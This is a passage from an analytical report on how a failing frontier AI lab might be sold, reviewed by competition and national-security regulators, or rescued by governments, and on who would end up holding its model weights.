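Together they had about $421 billion, a third of OpenAI's valuation. At a tenth of that valuation, $125 billion, Alphabet would have had just enough cash to buy OpenAI, and Amazon would have been slightly short. Either company would then have needed to borrow to keep its own business running.

Potential buyers are probably less able to afford an acquisition now, because heavy spending on data centres had left Amazon and Google burning cash by the summer. In October, KSL carried a report that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to fund its own AI expansion. The $75 billion from SpaceX's listing wouldn't cover the $125 billion either.

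Paying in shares would make a takeover much easier. If a company worth $4 trillion issued $125 billion of new shares to buy a lab, the lab's owners would get 3% of the combined company. At the full price of $1.25 trillion, they would get 24%, which the buyer's shareholders would be far less likely to accept. The lab's owners might prefer shares too, since they would gain if the lab recovered.

The buyer would also have to fund the lab afterwards. OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, and its purchase commitments are more than five times the $125 billion price. Microsoft would have an advantage because OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. If Microsoft bought OpenAI, that promise would be between two parts of the same business. Microsoft would still have to pay for the electricity and chips, but it could decide how much computing power OpenAI needed.

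Amazon and Google have similar positions at Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion through July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion through April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. But about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud marketplaces. If one of the three bought Anthropic, the other two might stop promoting Claude, so the business could be worth less after the sale.

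Anthropic may have more cash than any of these companies. It had about $131 billion before its listing, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, and the share sales added almost $118 billion before fees. It could pay $125 billion for a struggling OpenAI, but that would use half the money it has for its own computing commitments. It would also face the hardest competition review of any likely buyer.

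Sovereign funds have more assets than the technology companies have cash. Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion, and the largest funds in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia hold roughly $1 trillion each. But most of this money is already invested, and Norway's fund can't own more than 10% of a listed company's voting shares. Several Gulf funds could together pay $125 billion, but they would need a technology company to run the lab, and the US government would have to approve the buyers.

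### How competition authorities would judge a merger

US law prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department enforce it, and they often start by using the Herfindahl index to measure how concentrated a market is. The index squares each company's percentage share of the market and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, while 100 equal companies score 100.

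If four labs each have 25% of the market, the index is 4 × 25², or 2,500. If two of them merge, the new company has 50% and the index rises by 1,250 points to 50² + 25² + 25², or 3,750. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800.

The increase equals twice the product of the two companies' shares. A buyer with only 4% of this market would raise the index by 200 points if it bought a lab with 25%. A buyer with 2% would raise it by 100, which is the limit. Amazon's and Microsoft's models are much less successful than Google's, but either company could still exceed the limit. Apple might not, since it relies largely on other companies' models. It also had about $132 billion of cash and securities at the end of its 2025 financial year, so it is one of the few buyers with both the money and a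 reasonable chance of approval.

The result depends on how the agencies define the market. They could count paying customers, weekly users or sales to businesses, and they could include or leave out free models. The merging companies can argue that current market shares are a poor guide to future competition. In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed a coal merger because one of the companies had too little uncommitted coal to be a strong competitor in the future. A lab that could no longer afford to train new models could make a similar argument.

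Authorities also look at whether a buyer could cut off its rivals. If Amazon bought Anthropic, for example, it might stop selling Claude through Google's and Microsoft's clouds, or favour Anthropic over other labs when computing power is scarce. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into AI partnerships when she chaired the FTC, said in November that the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators. A promise to keep serving rivals on equal terms might satisfy a regulator on this point, but it wouldn't replace a competitor lost when two labs merge.

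### Can a licence-and-hire deal avoid review?

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in September 2024 that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger. Microsoft had hired nearly all of Inflection's team and gained access to its technology without buying the company. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. That reasoning would be hard to apply to OpenAI, which has 1.2 billion weekly users.

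The CMA had more trouble with stakes that developed gradually. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control of its commercial policy, so the partnership didn't qualify for review. If Microsoft now took control, it would cross a further legal threshold and the CMA could investigate.

The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger but never ruled on whether it harmed competition. Inflection earned too little in Europe to meet the normal thresholds, so the Commission relied on referrals from seven member states. In September 2024 the EU's highest court decided in a separate case, *Illumina v Commission*, that national authorities can't refer mergers they have no power to review themselves, and the seven countries withdrew their requests. Germany's competition authority later found that the deal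 was a merger but that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the authority to review it. OpenAI's sales are so much larger that a full takeover would almost certainly meet the EU thresholds.

The FTC opened inquiries into the Inflection and Adept deals in 2024, but by then the staff had already moved. Deals are hard to undo years later. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014, because the agency hadn't proved that Meta still had a monopoly. The AI market changes so fast that antitrust agencies have a strong reason to challenge a takeover before it closes.

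### The failing-firm defence

Under the failing-firm defence, authorities may allow an otherwise harmful merger if the company being bought would have gone out of business anyway. The US guidelines set three conditions, based on Supreme Court decisions, and a lab would have to meet all of them.

First, the company must be unable to pay its debts in the near future. OpenAI doesn't meet this condition today, since it probably has enough cash to last until at least late 2027. It would meet the condition once its cash was nearly gone and no investor would provide more.

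Second, the lab must have little or no prospect of reorganising successfully in bankruptcy. It could probably show this if it was still burning tens of billions of dollars a year. The argument would be weaker if the lab could break even by dropping contracts and delaying its next model.

The third condition, and the hardest to meet, is that the company must have looked in good faith for other buyers that would keep it in the market with less harm to competition, and found none. The US guidelines count any offer above the liquidation value of the assets as a reasonable alternative. If Google offered $125 billion for OpenAI and Apple offered $40 billion, the agencies could insist on Apple even though OpenAI's creditors would get $85 billion less.

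Searching for other buyers also takes time, which a lab in trouble may not have. The lack of alternatives would be easiest to show if funding had stopped for the whole industry. If investors had refused only OpenAI, several rich companies might want to buy it. An investor might also offer to keep it independent. In 1997, when Apple was in serious trouble, Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting Apple shares, and Apple remained a competitor.

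European and British authorities apply similar tests. Under the EU's guidelines, regulators also consider whether the failing company's assets would leave the market without the merger. If OpenAI closed, someone would probably buy its weights and hire its researchers, so it could be difficult to prove that its assets would leave the market.

Amazon's investment in the food-delivery company Deliveroo shows how quickly the failing-firm defence can stop applying. In April 2020 the CMA provisionally accepted that Deliveroo would go out of business without Amazon's money, because the pandemic had hit its sales and other investors were unwilling to help. By June Deliveroo's business had recovered, and the CMA dropped that reasoning. It approved the investment in August because it decided that a 16% stake wouldn't harm competition enough to block the deal. A lab would face the same problem if investors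 became more optimistic while regulators were still reviewing its deal.

### Could a foreign buyer take over a US lab?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases for national-security risks. It can examine any deal that gives a foreign buyer control of a US company, including a sale in bankruptcy. It can also examine smaller investments in companies with sensitive technology or personal data if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions. A frontier lab would probably count as such a company.

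A full review takes up to 45 days, followed by an investigation of up to 45 more. If the committee can't resolve its concerns, the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. The whole process can take 105 days, and companies often withdraw and refile to get more time. A lab burning $40 billion a year would use up about $11.5 billion in 105 days.

In 2018 President Trump blocked a $117 billion bid for the US chipmaker Qualcomm from Broadcom, which was then based in Singapore. The government feared that Broadcom would cut research spending, which would let China take the lead in mobile networks. The same concern could apply to a foreign buyer of an AI lab that planned to save money by stopping work on new models. A Chinese company would have almost no chance of approval.

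Buyers from allied countries might get approval with conditions. President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, but President Trump allowed it that June after the companies gave the government a special share with veto rights. To take control of OpenAI, SoftBank or an Abu Dhabi fund might have to accept similar terms, such as American directors and limits on access to the model weights. They can avoid many of these problems by remaining passive investors, but then somebody else has to run the company.

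A foreign investor has already bought a stake in a frontier lab through another company's bankruptcy. The collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned almost 8% of Anthropic and sold most of that stake in March 2024 for $884 million. An Abu Dhabi fund bought the largest part, for about $500 million. Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi investors on national-security grounds.

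## Would a government step in?

The US government probably wouldn't spend the tens of billions of dollars needed to rescue a frontier lab, because Congress would have to approve the money. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and some of them have publicly opposed an AI bailout. President Trump could offer smaller or less direct help without Congress, such as contracts and looser rules. OpenAI's cash would probably run out before the next president takes office in January 2029, although it could last slightly longer if the company's forecasts are right.

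### Forms of help, from weakest to strongest

The mildest way for the government to help a lab is to buy more from it. Federal agencies can do this under ordinary procurement law if Congress has funded the purchases. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. $200 million would cover less than two days of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2027. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, also lets defence agencies pay a contractor more than it is owed if national defence requires it, but Congress must fund these payments too.

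A loan guarantee, or backstop, is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower doesn't. In an invented example, a data centre costs $10 billion, and banks will lend $6 billion at 9% interest without a guarantee or $9 billion at 5% with one. With the guarantee, the developer needs only $1 billion of its own money instead of $4 billion, and pays $450 million a year in interest instead of $540 million. The government pays nothing at first. But if it estimates a 20% chance of default and would lose half the loan, its expected loss is $900 million. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 generally requires Congress to provide for that loss in advance.

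No existing guarantee programme is meant to cover a lab's running losses. The Energy Department can guarantee loans for power projects, and the CHIPS Act of 2022 allows loans for chip factories. Congress has twice passed a law mainly to help one company borrow: the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 and Chrysler in 1979. Both companies survived, and the government profited from the fees and warrants it received.

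The government can also buy shares, which gives the lab cash it never has to repay. No law gives the Treasury a general power to do this. The Trump administration has instead asked for shares in return for money that Congress had already approved. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give about $2 billion to nine quantum computing companies in exchange for shares, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the government had stakes in about 40 companies by October, although no agency publishes a list. To do the same for OpenAI, officials would need a grant programme that covers AI models and has tens of billions of dollars.

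Temporary control means officials run a company, or choose who does, until they can sell it. A president can't simply order this. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. But the government can gain control with a company's consent by making control a condition of a loan.

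Permanent nationalisation would require a new law, and the Fifth Amendment obliges the government to compensate the owners. That would be hugely expensive if the lab were healthy, but not if its shares had become almost worthless. The cheapest route would be to bid in a bankruptcy sale, which would leave most of the old debts behind. The government would then have to cover the lab's losses.

### Why the rules for failing banks don't apply

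When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes it over, often on a Friday, and tries to reopen it under a new owner by Monday. The FDIC protects deposits with a fund that banks pay into. AI labs have no deposits and don't pay into a fund like this. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a similar procedure for other large financial companies, but a company normally qualifies only if at least 85% of its revenue comes from financial activities, which rules out an AI lab.

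Congress could write a similar law for labs, but a lab would be harder to hand over than a bank. The FDIC can move a failed bank's deposits to another bank in a weekend, while a lab's service depends on its own models, staff and rented computers.

### What the Federal Reserve could lend

Under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, the Federal Reserve can lend to companies that aren't banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In 2008 it used this power to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. The Dodd-Frank Act later barred the Fed from setting up a programme to save a single company, and the Fed's own rules require at least five eligible borrowers. The Fed also can't lend to an insolvent company, and it must take enough security to protect taxpayers from losses.

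The Fed needs the Treasury secretary's approval for such a programme but not a vote in Congress. Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, points out that the broad programmes of 2020 showed how widely the Fed can use this power. But OpenAI would have struggled to qualify for those programmes. A company could sell new bonds to the Fed in 2020 only if it had an investment-grade rating shortly before the programme began. The Fed limited its loans to medium-sized businesses to a multiple of each borrower's earnings, so a company with no earnings could not get one.

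The Fed could design a programme with easier terms for AI companies, but a lab would still have little to offer as collateral. The Fed could more easily lend to the lab's suppliers, or to banks that hold the suppliers' loans.

The Treasury has its own emergency money in the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which it can use with the president's approval. The fund exists mainly to steady the dollar, but in 2008 the Treasury used it to guarantee money-market funds. Using it for an AI lab would depart even further from that purpose, and opponents would probably challenge it in court.

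### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defence orders first and direct scarce supplies to national defence. If the military relied on a struggling lab, the president might be able to order a cloud company to keep serving it, but somebody would still have to pay for the service.

The Act also allows loans, guarantees and purchases to expand production that matters for defence. The government may not use these guarantees mainly to prevent a bankruptcy unless the president certifies that the bankruptcy would do direct and substantial harm to defence production, and sends Congress a justification at least 10 days beforehand. A lab could qualify if it did enough defence work. Money is the larger obstacle, because Congress has usually given the programme less than $1 billion a year. Congress must also renew most of the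 Act every few years.

### The backstop dispute of November 2025

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to Tangermann's *No Bailouts*. She was at a Wall Street Journal conference, discussing how OpenAI would pay for chips. In a fuller version of her remarks carried by The Blaze, she said a guarantee would make borrowing cheaper and let a company borrow more against the same asset.

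Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. The next day Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers shouldn't bail out companies that make bad decisions, Tom's Hardware (2025) reports. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a federal bailout and said of the leading developers, "If one fails, others will take its place." On 7 November officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

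OpenAI's denial was narrower than it sounded. Altman acknowledged that the company had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. In October it had also asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. Even when clarifying her remarks, Friar spoke of "the private sector and government playing their part" (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the White House on 18 November that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the economy so that officials would have to rescue it.

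A tax credit reduces a developer's costs without committing the government to cover its losses, so OpenAI could ask for one and still truthfully say it wanted no bailout. White House officials ruled out a bailout at a time when OpenAI could still raise money easily, and they might think differently if it were about to close.

### Proposals for a public stake

The debate changed in June 2026, when politicians began to discuss taking shares in the labs while they were still valuable. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on top AI companies, payable in stock, while supporters in the industry had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind. Sanders argued that everybody should share in the wealth because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* backed him and argued for going further.

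On 5 June, Trump said that making the public a partner in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). By then, White House officials had been talking to Altman about the idea for over a year, according to CNBC reporting that Deutscher cites. OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, which might pay dividends to American households. In early July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI. Anthropic had held no such talks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

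Neither plan would help a lab that was short of money, because a company that donates shares, or pays a tax in shares, receives no cash. Both plans assume that the labs will become very profitable. If a lab failed, the public's shares would probably be worth nothing.

A stake could still make a rescue more likely, because it would give the government something to lose. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which would give officials a financial reason to help the company grow. But the incentive to pay for a full rescue is weaker than that figure suggests, because a government with a 5% stake would recover the cost of a $40 billion rescue only if it preserved $800 billion of the company's value.

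The government would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be regulating a company it partly owned (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). The government already regulates AI labs. In June, for example, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models and later lifted them. If the department had owned shares in OpenAI, Anthropic could have asked whether the controls were meant to protect the public or the department's investment.

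*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that no legal mechanism existed for a public stake in OpenAI when Trump took up the idea. Existing law lets the Treasury accept donated shares only if it sells them and uses the money to reduce the national debt. A permanent fund that paid dividends would need a new law.

In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the labs. But when asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By early December the government had announced no stake in either company, and Congress had not passed Sanders's tax.

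The idea is likely to outlast Trump, though. Progressives are already considering how to use the government's stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election, according to *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026).

### The bailout debate of autumn 2026

As AI shares fell in the autumn, 13 House Democrats introduced a resolution on 29 October against any future bailout of insolvent AI companies or financial companies exposed to them (Casar, 2026). The resolution names emergency lending by the Fed, the Exchange Stabilization Fund, direct investment and debt guarantees. It calls for failed labs to go through ordinary bankruptcy and for the government to help workers, pensioners and poorer households directly.

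The resolution is nonbinding (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*), and its 13 sponsors are a small minority of House Democrats. But the position also has some appeal on the right. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, urged Republicans to adopt it.

Five days later Democrats won the House and the Senate. Maxine Waters, who introduced the resolution with Greg Casar, is now in line to chair the House Financial Services Committee, according to Manríquez. The resolution expires with the current Congress in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar has said he wants an early vote. On 20 November the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asked Democrats to refuse public money for the industry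 under any circumstances.

The new majority can block money more easily than it can take away powers the president already has. A law to stop the Fed or the Treasury from helping AI companies would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A rescue that needed new money would have to pass a Democratic House and would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, which would require support from both parties.

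Help that costs the government little is harder to block. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, in which the government hands over cash or guarantees, and covert ones, in which it props up troubled companies through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. Their main example of a covert bailout is a large bill that would make data centres easier to build. The Senate passed it in November and sent it to the House. They also cite the financial regulator's decision to exempt some data-centre debt from its usual rules, and a White House request that agencies limit companies' liability for cyberattacks.

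These measures could make it cheaper to build data centres and easier to sell the debt. But "bailout" is a strong word for them, because the permitting bill doesn't commit the government to covering AI companies' losses, as Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer acknowledge. Faster permits also don't give a lab the cash to pay next month's cloud bill. Looser rules on debt could also make a later crisis worse by spreading the risk to more investors.

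### Should the public own a failed lab?

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose splitting each company in two. A public laboratory would develop the models under Congress's supervision, and the computers would become a regulated utility, like electricity or water. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and researchers would earn civil-service pay.

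Supporters of public AI labs argue that a lab can be useful to the public even if it never earns enough to satisfy investors. A public lab could publish its models, refuse advertising and stop racing to build ever larger systems. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, and the United States has long paid for national laboratories in other fields.

A public frontier lab would be expensive to run. Schneier and Sanders put the federal research budget at about $200 billion. OpenAI's research and development alone costs nearly a quarter of that, roughly $48 billion a year at the rate estimated for the third quarter. A public lab could spend much less by training fewer models, but it might then fall behind the frontier. It would also struggle to keep researchers on civil-service pay when Google could offer them far more.

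Schneier and Sanders's argument is in tension with their claim that the best models are nearly interchangeable and that free ones are only months behind. If that claim is right, the public would lose little when one lab closed, because its users could switch. Their argument is stronger if investors abandon all the independent labs at once, leaving only a few large companies that could raise prices or restrict access.

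Others worry about who would control a public lab. Several readers of Schneier's blog said they didn't trust the current administration with one. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, Kyrylenko (2026) makes a similar objection to partial government stakes, which she thinks would concentrate even more power in Washington. Congressional supervision would reduce this risk but not remove it, because presidents normally appoint the heads of federal agencies.

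### Why opponents would let a lab fail

Opponents of a bailout rely heavily on the example of the 2008 bank bailouts. *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Barack Obama's presidency suffered because voters thought he had rescued bankers and abandoned everyone else. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also wants politicians to prepare to resist demands for a bailout (Sherer, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*).

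The economic argument against promising a rescue is moral hazard. If lenders expect the government to repay them, they have less reason to ask whether a data centre will ever make money. They lend more on easier terms, so the eventual losses are larger. Ruling out a rescue today might therefore make a crisis less likely, but only if lenders believe that politicians would stick to that decision.

Another objection is that a rescue would be unnecessary. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, sees no parallel between technology companies and banks, because failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley. One of Schneier's readers says that if the companies fail, somebody will buy what is left of them.

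A private buyer would probably take over the lab, especially if investors had refused to fund only that one. But the richest buyers are large technology companies, so avoiding a bailout this way could leave the industry more concentrated. Casar's resolution says that bankruptcies shouldn't add to the market power of large companies. As with the failing-firm defence, that might mean accepting a lower bid from a smaller buyer. If funding stopped for every lab, there might be no good private bid.

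### Would a lab's failure endanger the economy?

AI companies make up a large part of the US stock market. According to Casar's resolution, AI-related shares have produced as much as 75% of the S&P 500's returns since October 2022, and ten or fewer companies are worth more than $27 trillion, over 80% of annual US output. Shareholders could therefore lose a lot if the AI boom ended. But these figures don't show that the failure of one lab would cause such losses, and the resolution describes these large companies as posting record profits.

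Debt matters more than share prices in a financial crisis. The technology crash of 2000 wiped out trillions of dollars in share value but led to only a mild recession. Mortgage losses did far more damage in 2008 because banks had bought the mortgages with borrowed money. According to the resolution, AI companies have trillions of dollars of debt, much of it from private lenders that disclose little. In OpenAI's case, the danger comes mainly from suppliers that have borrowed to serve it.

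If a lab's failure threatens the financial system, the best remedy is to help sound banks and suppliers through the panic and let the lab go bankrupt. The Fed's emergency powers are far better suited to this than to rescuing a lab. In 2009 the Treasury similarly guaranteed payments that carmakers owed to their parts suppliers. A government could also help workers who lost their jobs, as the resolution proposes, without saving any company.

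### Would it endanger national security?

To justify a rescue on security grounds, the government would instead have to argue that the United States would lose an ability it couldn't replace. That is hard to argue for OpenAI while Anthropic and Google also build frontier models, and Sacks's claim that others would take a failed lab's place is strongest against this argument. Still, agencies that had built their systems around the failed lab's model would need time to switch, and the government may want several suppliers so that none of them can dictate terms.

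Even a strong security argument would justify only a limited rescue. The government could pay to keep the lab's models running for its own use, block a sale to a hostile foreign buyer and offer jobs to key researchers. It wouldn't need to repay the lab's creditors or take on its computing contracts. If officials wanted another independent developer to survive for years, they would have to do more, perhaps by buying shares or promising large orders. They would also need to explain why public money should go to the failing lab instead of a healthier one.

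### What the carmakers and Intel show

The rescue of General Motors and Chrysler is the closest American precedent for saving a large company that had run out of money. The government's investment in Intel, a very different deal, is the model Trump mentions most.

| | General Motors, 2009 | Chrysler, 2009 | Intel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | About $50 billion | About $12.5 billion | $8.9 billion |
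| US government's first stake | 61% | 10% | 10% |
| Existing shareholders | Lost everything | Lost everything | Kept their shares |
| Main conditions | New chief executive, bankruptcy, deep cuts | Bankruptcy, partnership with Fiat | Few; the government has no board seat |
| Result for taxpayers | Loss of about $11 billion | Loss of about $1.3 billion | Paper gain so far |

The US government rescued General Motors and Chrysler with money from a fund it can no longer use for new rescues. After a rescue bill failed in the Senate in December 2008, President Bush lent to both companies from the $700 billion fund that Congress had created to stabilise banks. The Obama administration rejected the companies' first recovery plans, forced out General Motors' chief executive and paid for the bankruptcies. The Treasury lost the power to make new commitments from the fund in 2010, so a president who failed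 to get a bill through Congress today would have no similar fund to use.

General Motors also had a business that could make money once it had shed debts, factories and brands, and it returned to profit in 2010. A similar rescue could work for a lab that would break even after dropping some of its computing contracts. But if OpenAI had to keep training costly new models to keep its customers, $50 billion would cover its shortfall for only about 15 months at the rate forecast for 2027.

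The carmakers also had more political support than a lab would. They employed well over 100,000 Americans, and their dealers and suppliers employed many more across the country. A frontier lab has far fewer staff, mostly in a few rich cities.

The US government bought a tenth of Intel in August 2025, when the company wasn't about to run out of cash. The government paid with $5.7 billion of grants it had already awarded Intel under the CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military, so Intel gave up the shares largely for money it had expected to receive anyway. The government paid $20.47 a share, less than the market price, and agreed to vote with Intel's board in most cases.

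Stan reports that Trump told *TIME* the government's Intel stake had made about $60 billion. A gain that large on 433 million shares would require a share price of about $159, nearly eight times what the government paid. The government would keep that gain only if the price stayed high until it sold. The gain is also weak evidence of what would happen with a lab that needed new money every month.

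The Intel deal may also have encouraged private investment, as Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel a few weeks later. If a small public stake persuaded private investors to return to a lab, the government wouldn't have to fund the lab alone. That could work if investors had doubts about one company, but it would be much less likely to work if they had stopped funding the whole industry. The $8.9 billion the government invested in Intel would cover OpenAI's forecast cash burn for less than three months.

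### What other governments could do

France's state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, and the French armed forces use its models. If Mistral ran out of money, EU rules would allow France to lend to it for up to six months. Longer support would need a restructuring plan approved by the European Commission, and a company can normally receive such aid only once in ten years. France could avoid these limits by investing on the same terms as private investors, but only if some were willing to invest. Mistral is much smaller than OpenAI, so a rescue would be easier for France to afford than one of OpenAI's size.

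Britain can act quickly when Parliament agrees. In April 2025 it passed a law in one day letting ministers take control of British Steel's plant in Scunthorpe, after its Chinese owner planned to close the blast furnaces. Ministers have shown less interest in saving AI companies. Private investors and suppliers rescued Stability AI in 2024, and Britain's most important lab, Google DeepMind, depends on Google for funding.

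China's government has more ways to help. State funds and local governments own shares in several AI developers, including Zhipu, and in 2025 the state launched a 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) fund for AI. When the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup went bankrupt in 2021, state-backed investors bought it through a court-supervised restructuring. But Chinese officials don't save every company they consider strategic. The local government in Wuhan took over the chipmaker HSMC in late 2020, and within months the company told its staff to leave.

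## Who would end up with the model weights?

A failed lab's model weights would most likely go to whoever bought the rest of its business. A buyer of OpenAI would probably have to share the existing models with Microsoft, which has a licence to them through 2032. The most dangerous outcome would be a disorderly shutdown that left copies on rented computers with nobody responsible for them.

### Why weights are an unusual asset

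Anyone who has a model's weights can make a perfect copy, so a bankrupt lab could sell the same model to several buyers, whereas a company can usually sell each of its other assets only once. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could also copy the weights without the lab noticing.

Labs protect weights mainly by keeping them secret. US copyright law requires a human author, and a computer calculates the weights, so copyright may not cover them. Information counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue anyone who steals it, but can't stop a rival from training an equally good model independently.

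The weights are also worth little without chips, software that fits the model, and engineers who know how to keep it working. A buyer who wants to build a successor needs the lab's training methods and data as well.

Companies' internal records already have a market. Lowenthal and Black (2026) report in *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies* that Google won an auction in August for the internal data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including years of emails and chat messages. Google bid $10 million for the data, which it wanted to use to improve its AI models. A frontier lab's internal messages would probably be worth far more to a rival, because they would show how the lab trained its models. But such archives also contain confidential legal advice and other companies' secrets, as Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026) warns, so somebody would have to check them before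 a sale.

### What the lab could pass on

When a company files for bankruptcy, its property becomes part of an "estate" that the court supervises. The estate gets the weights subject to any limits the lab already had on its rights to them. For example, a lab that has licensed its model to another company can't sell the model as if that licence didn't exist.

A frontier lab normally owns the weights it trained, but it licenses some of its data and software from others. A buyer usually needs the owners' consent to take over these licences, and courts disagree on whether the bankrupt lab needs that consent just to keep them.

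Suppose a lab licenses a publisher's news archive and wants to reorganise without selling anything. Federal courts in Boston use the "actual test", so the lab could keep the licence because it doesn't plan to transfer it. Federal courts in San Francisco use the "hypothetical test", so the lab would need the publisher's consent to keep the licence because it would need that consent to transfer it.

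Courts in Delaware, the other likely place for OpenAI or Anthropic to file, also use the hypothetical test. The choice of test matters much less if the lab sells its business, because the buyer would need consent under either test.

Spencer Fane's lawyers say courts haven't decided whether losing a data licence affects a model that the lab has already trained. If the weights legally depend on the licensed data, a publisher could hold up the sale of the whole model; otherwise, the buyer would only lose the right to use that data again. Until courts decide, a buyer would have to read each licence for terms about trained models and perhaps pay the most important publishers for their consent.

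### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

A company that holds a licence from a bankrupt lab has more protection than an ordinary customer. If the lab rejects the contract, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the licensee keep using the intellectual property for the rest of the term, as long as it pays any royalties. Trade secrets count as intellectual property under this rule, so a licence to secret weights probably qualifies, according to Baker Donelson. The licensee's rights generally survive a sale of the business.

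Microsoft's licence covers OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It became non-exclusive in April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced new terms with OpenAI. The announcement doesn't mention weights, but Lockwood's summary of the October 2025 terms indicates that Microsoft kept rights to the weights and to the code for running and fine-tuning the models. Under those terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were separate and due to expire by 2030.

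If OpenAI went bankrupt and rejected the contract, Microsoft could therefore probably go on using the existing models. This might cost Microsoft very little, because it no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. But section 365(n) protects intellectual property only as it stood on the day of the filing. Microsoft couldn't demand models that OpenAI trained afterwards, or make OpenAI's engineers help it run the old ones.

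Microsoft would also lose money if the contract were rejected. OpenAI has to pay it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and the remaining payments would probably become an unsecured claim. A buyer of OpenAI could keep the contract, which would mean sharing new models with Microsoft and continuing the payments, or leave it behind and compete with Microsoft, which could use the models it already had.

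Either choice would make the weights worth less to anyone except Microsoft. Suppose a model would earn its only seller $6 billion a year, but competition from a second seller would cut that to $3 billion. A bidder that expected Microsoft to offer the same model should pay about half as much.

The full contract is private, and it may limit what Microsoft could do with the models if OpenAI closed.

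### Copies on other companies' computers

Labs also keep working copies of their models in other companies' data centres. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI has been free to sell all its products through any cloud since April 2026.

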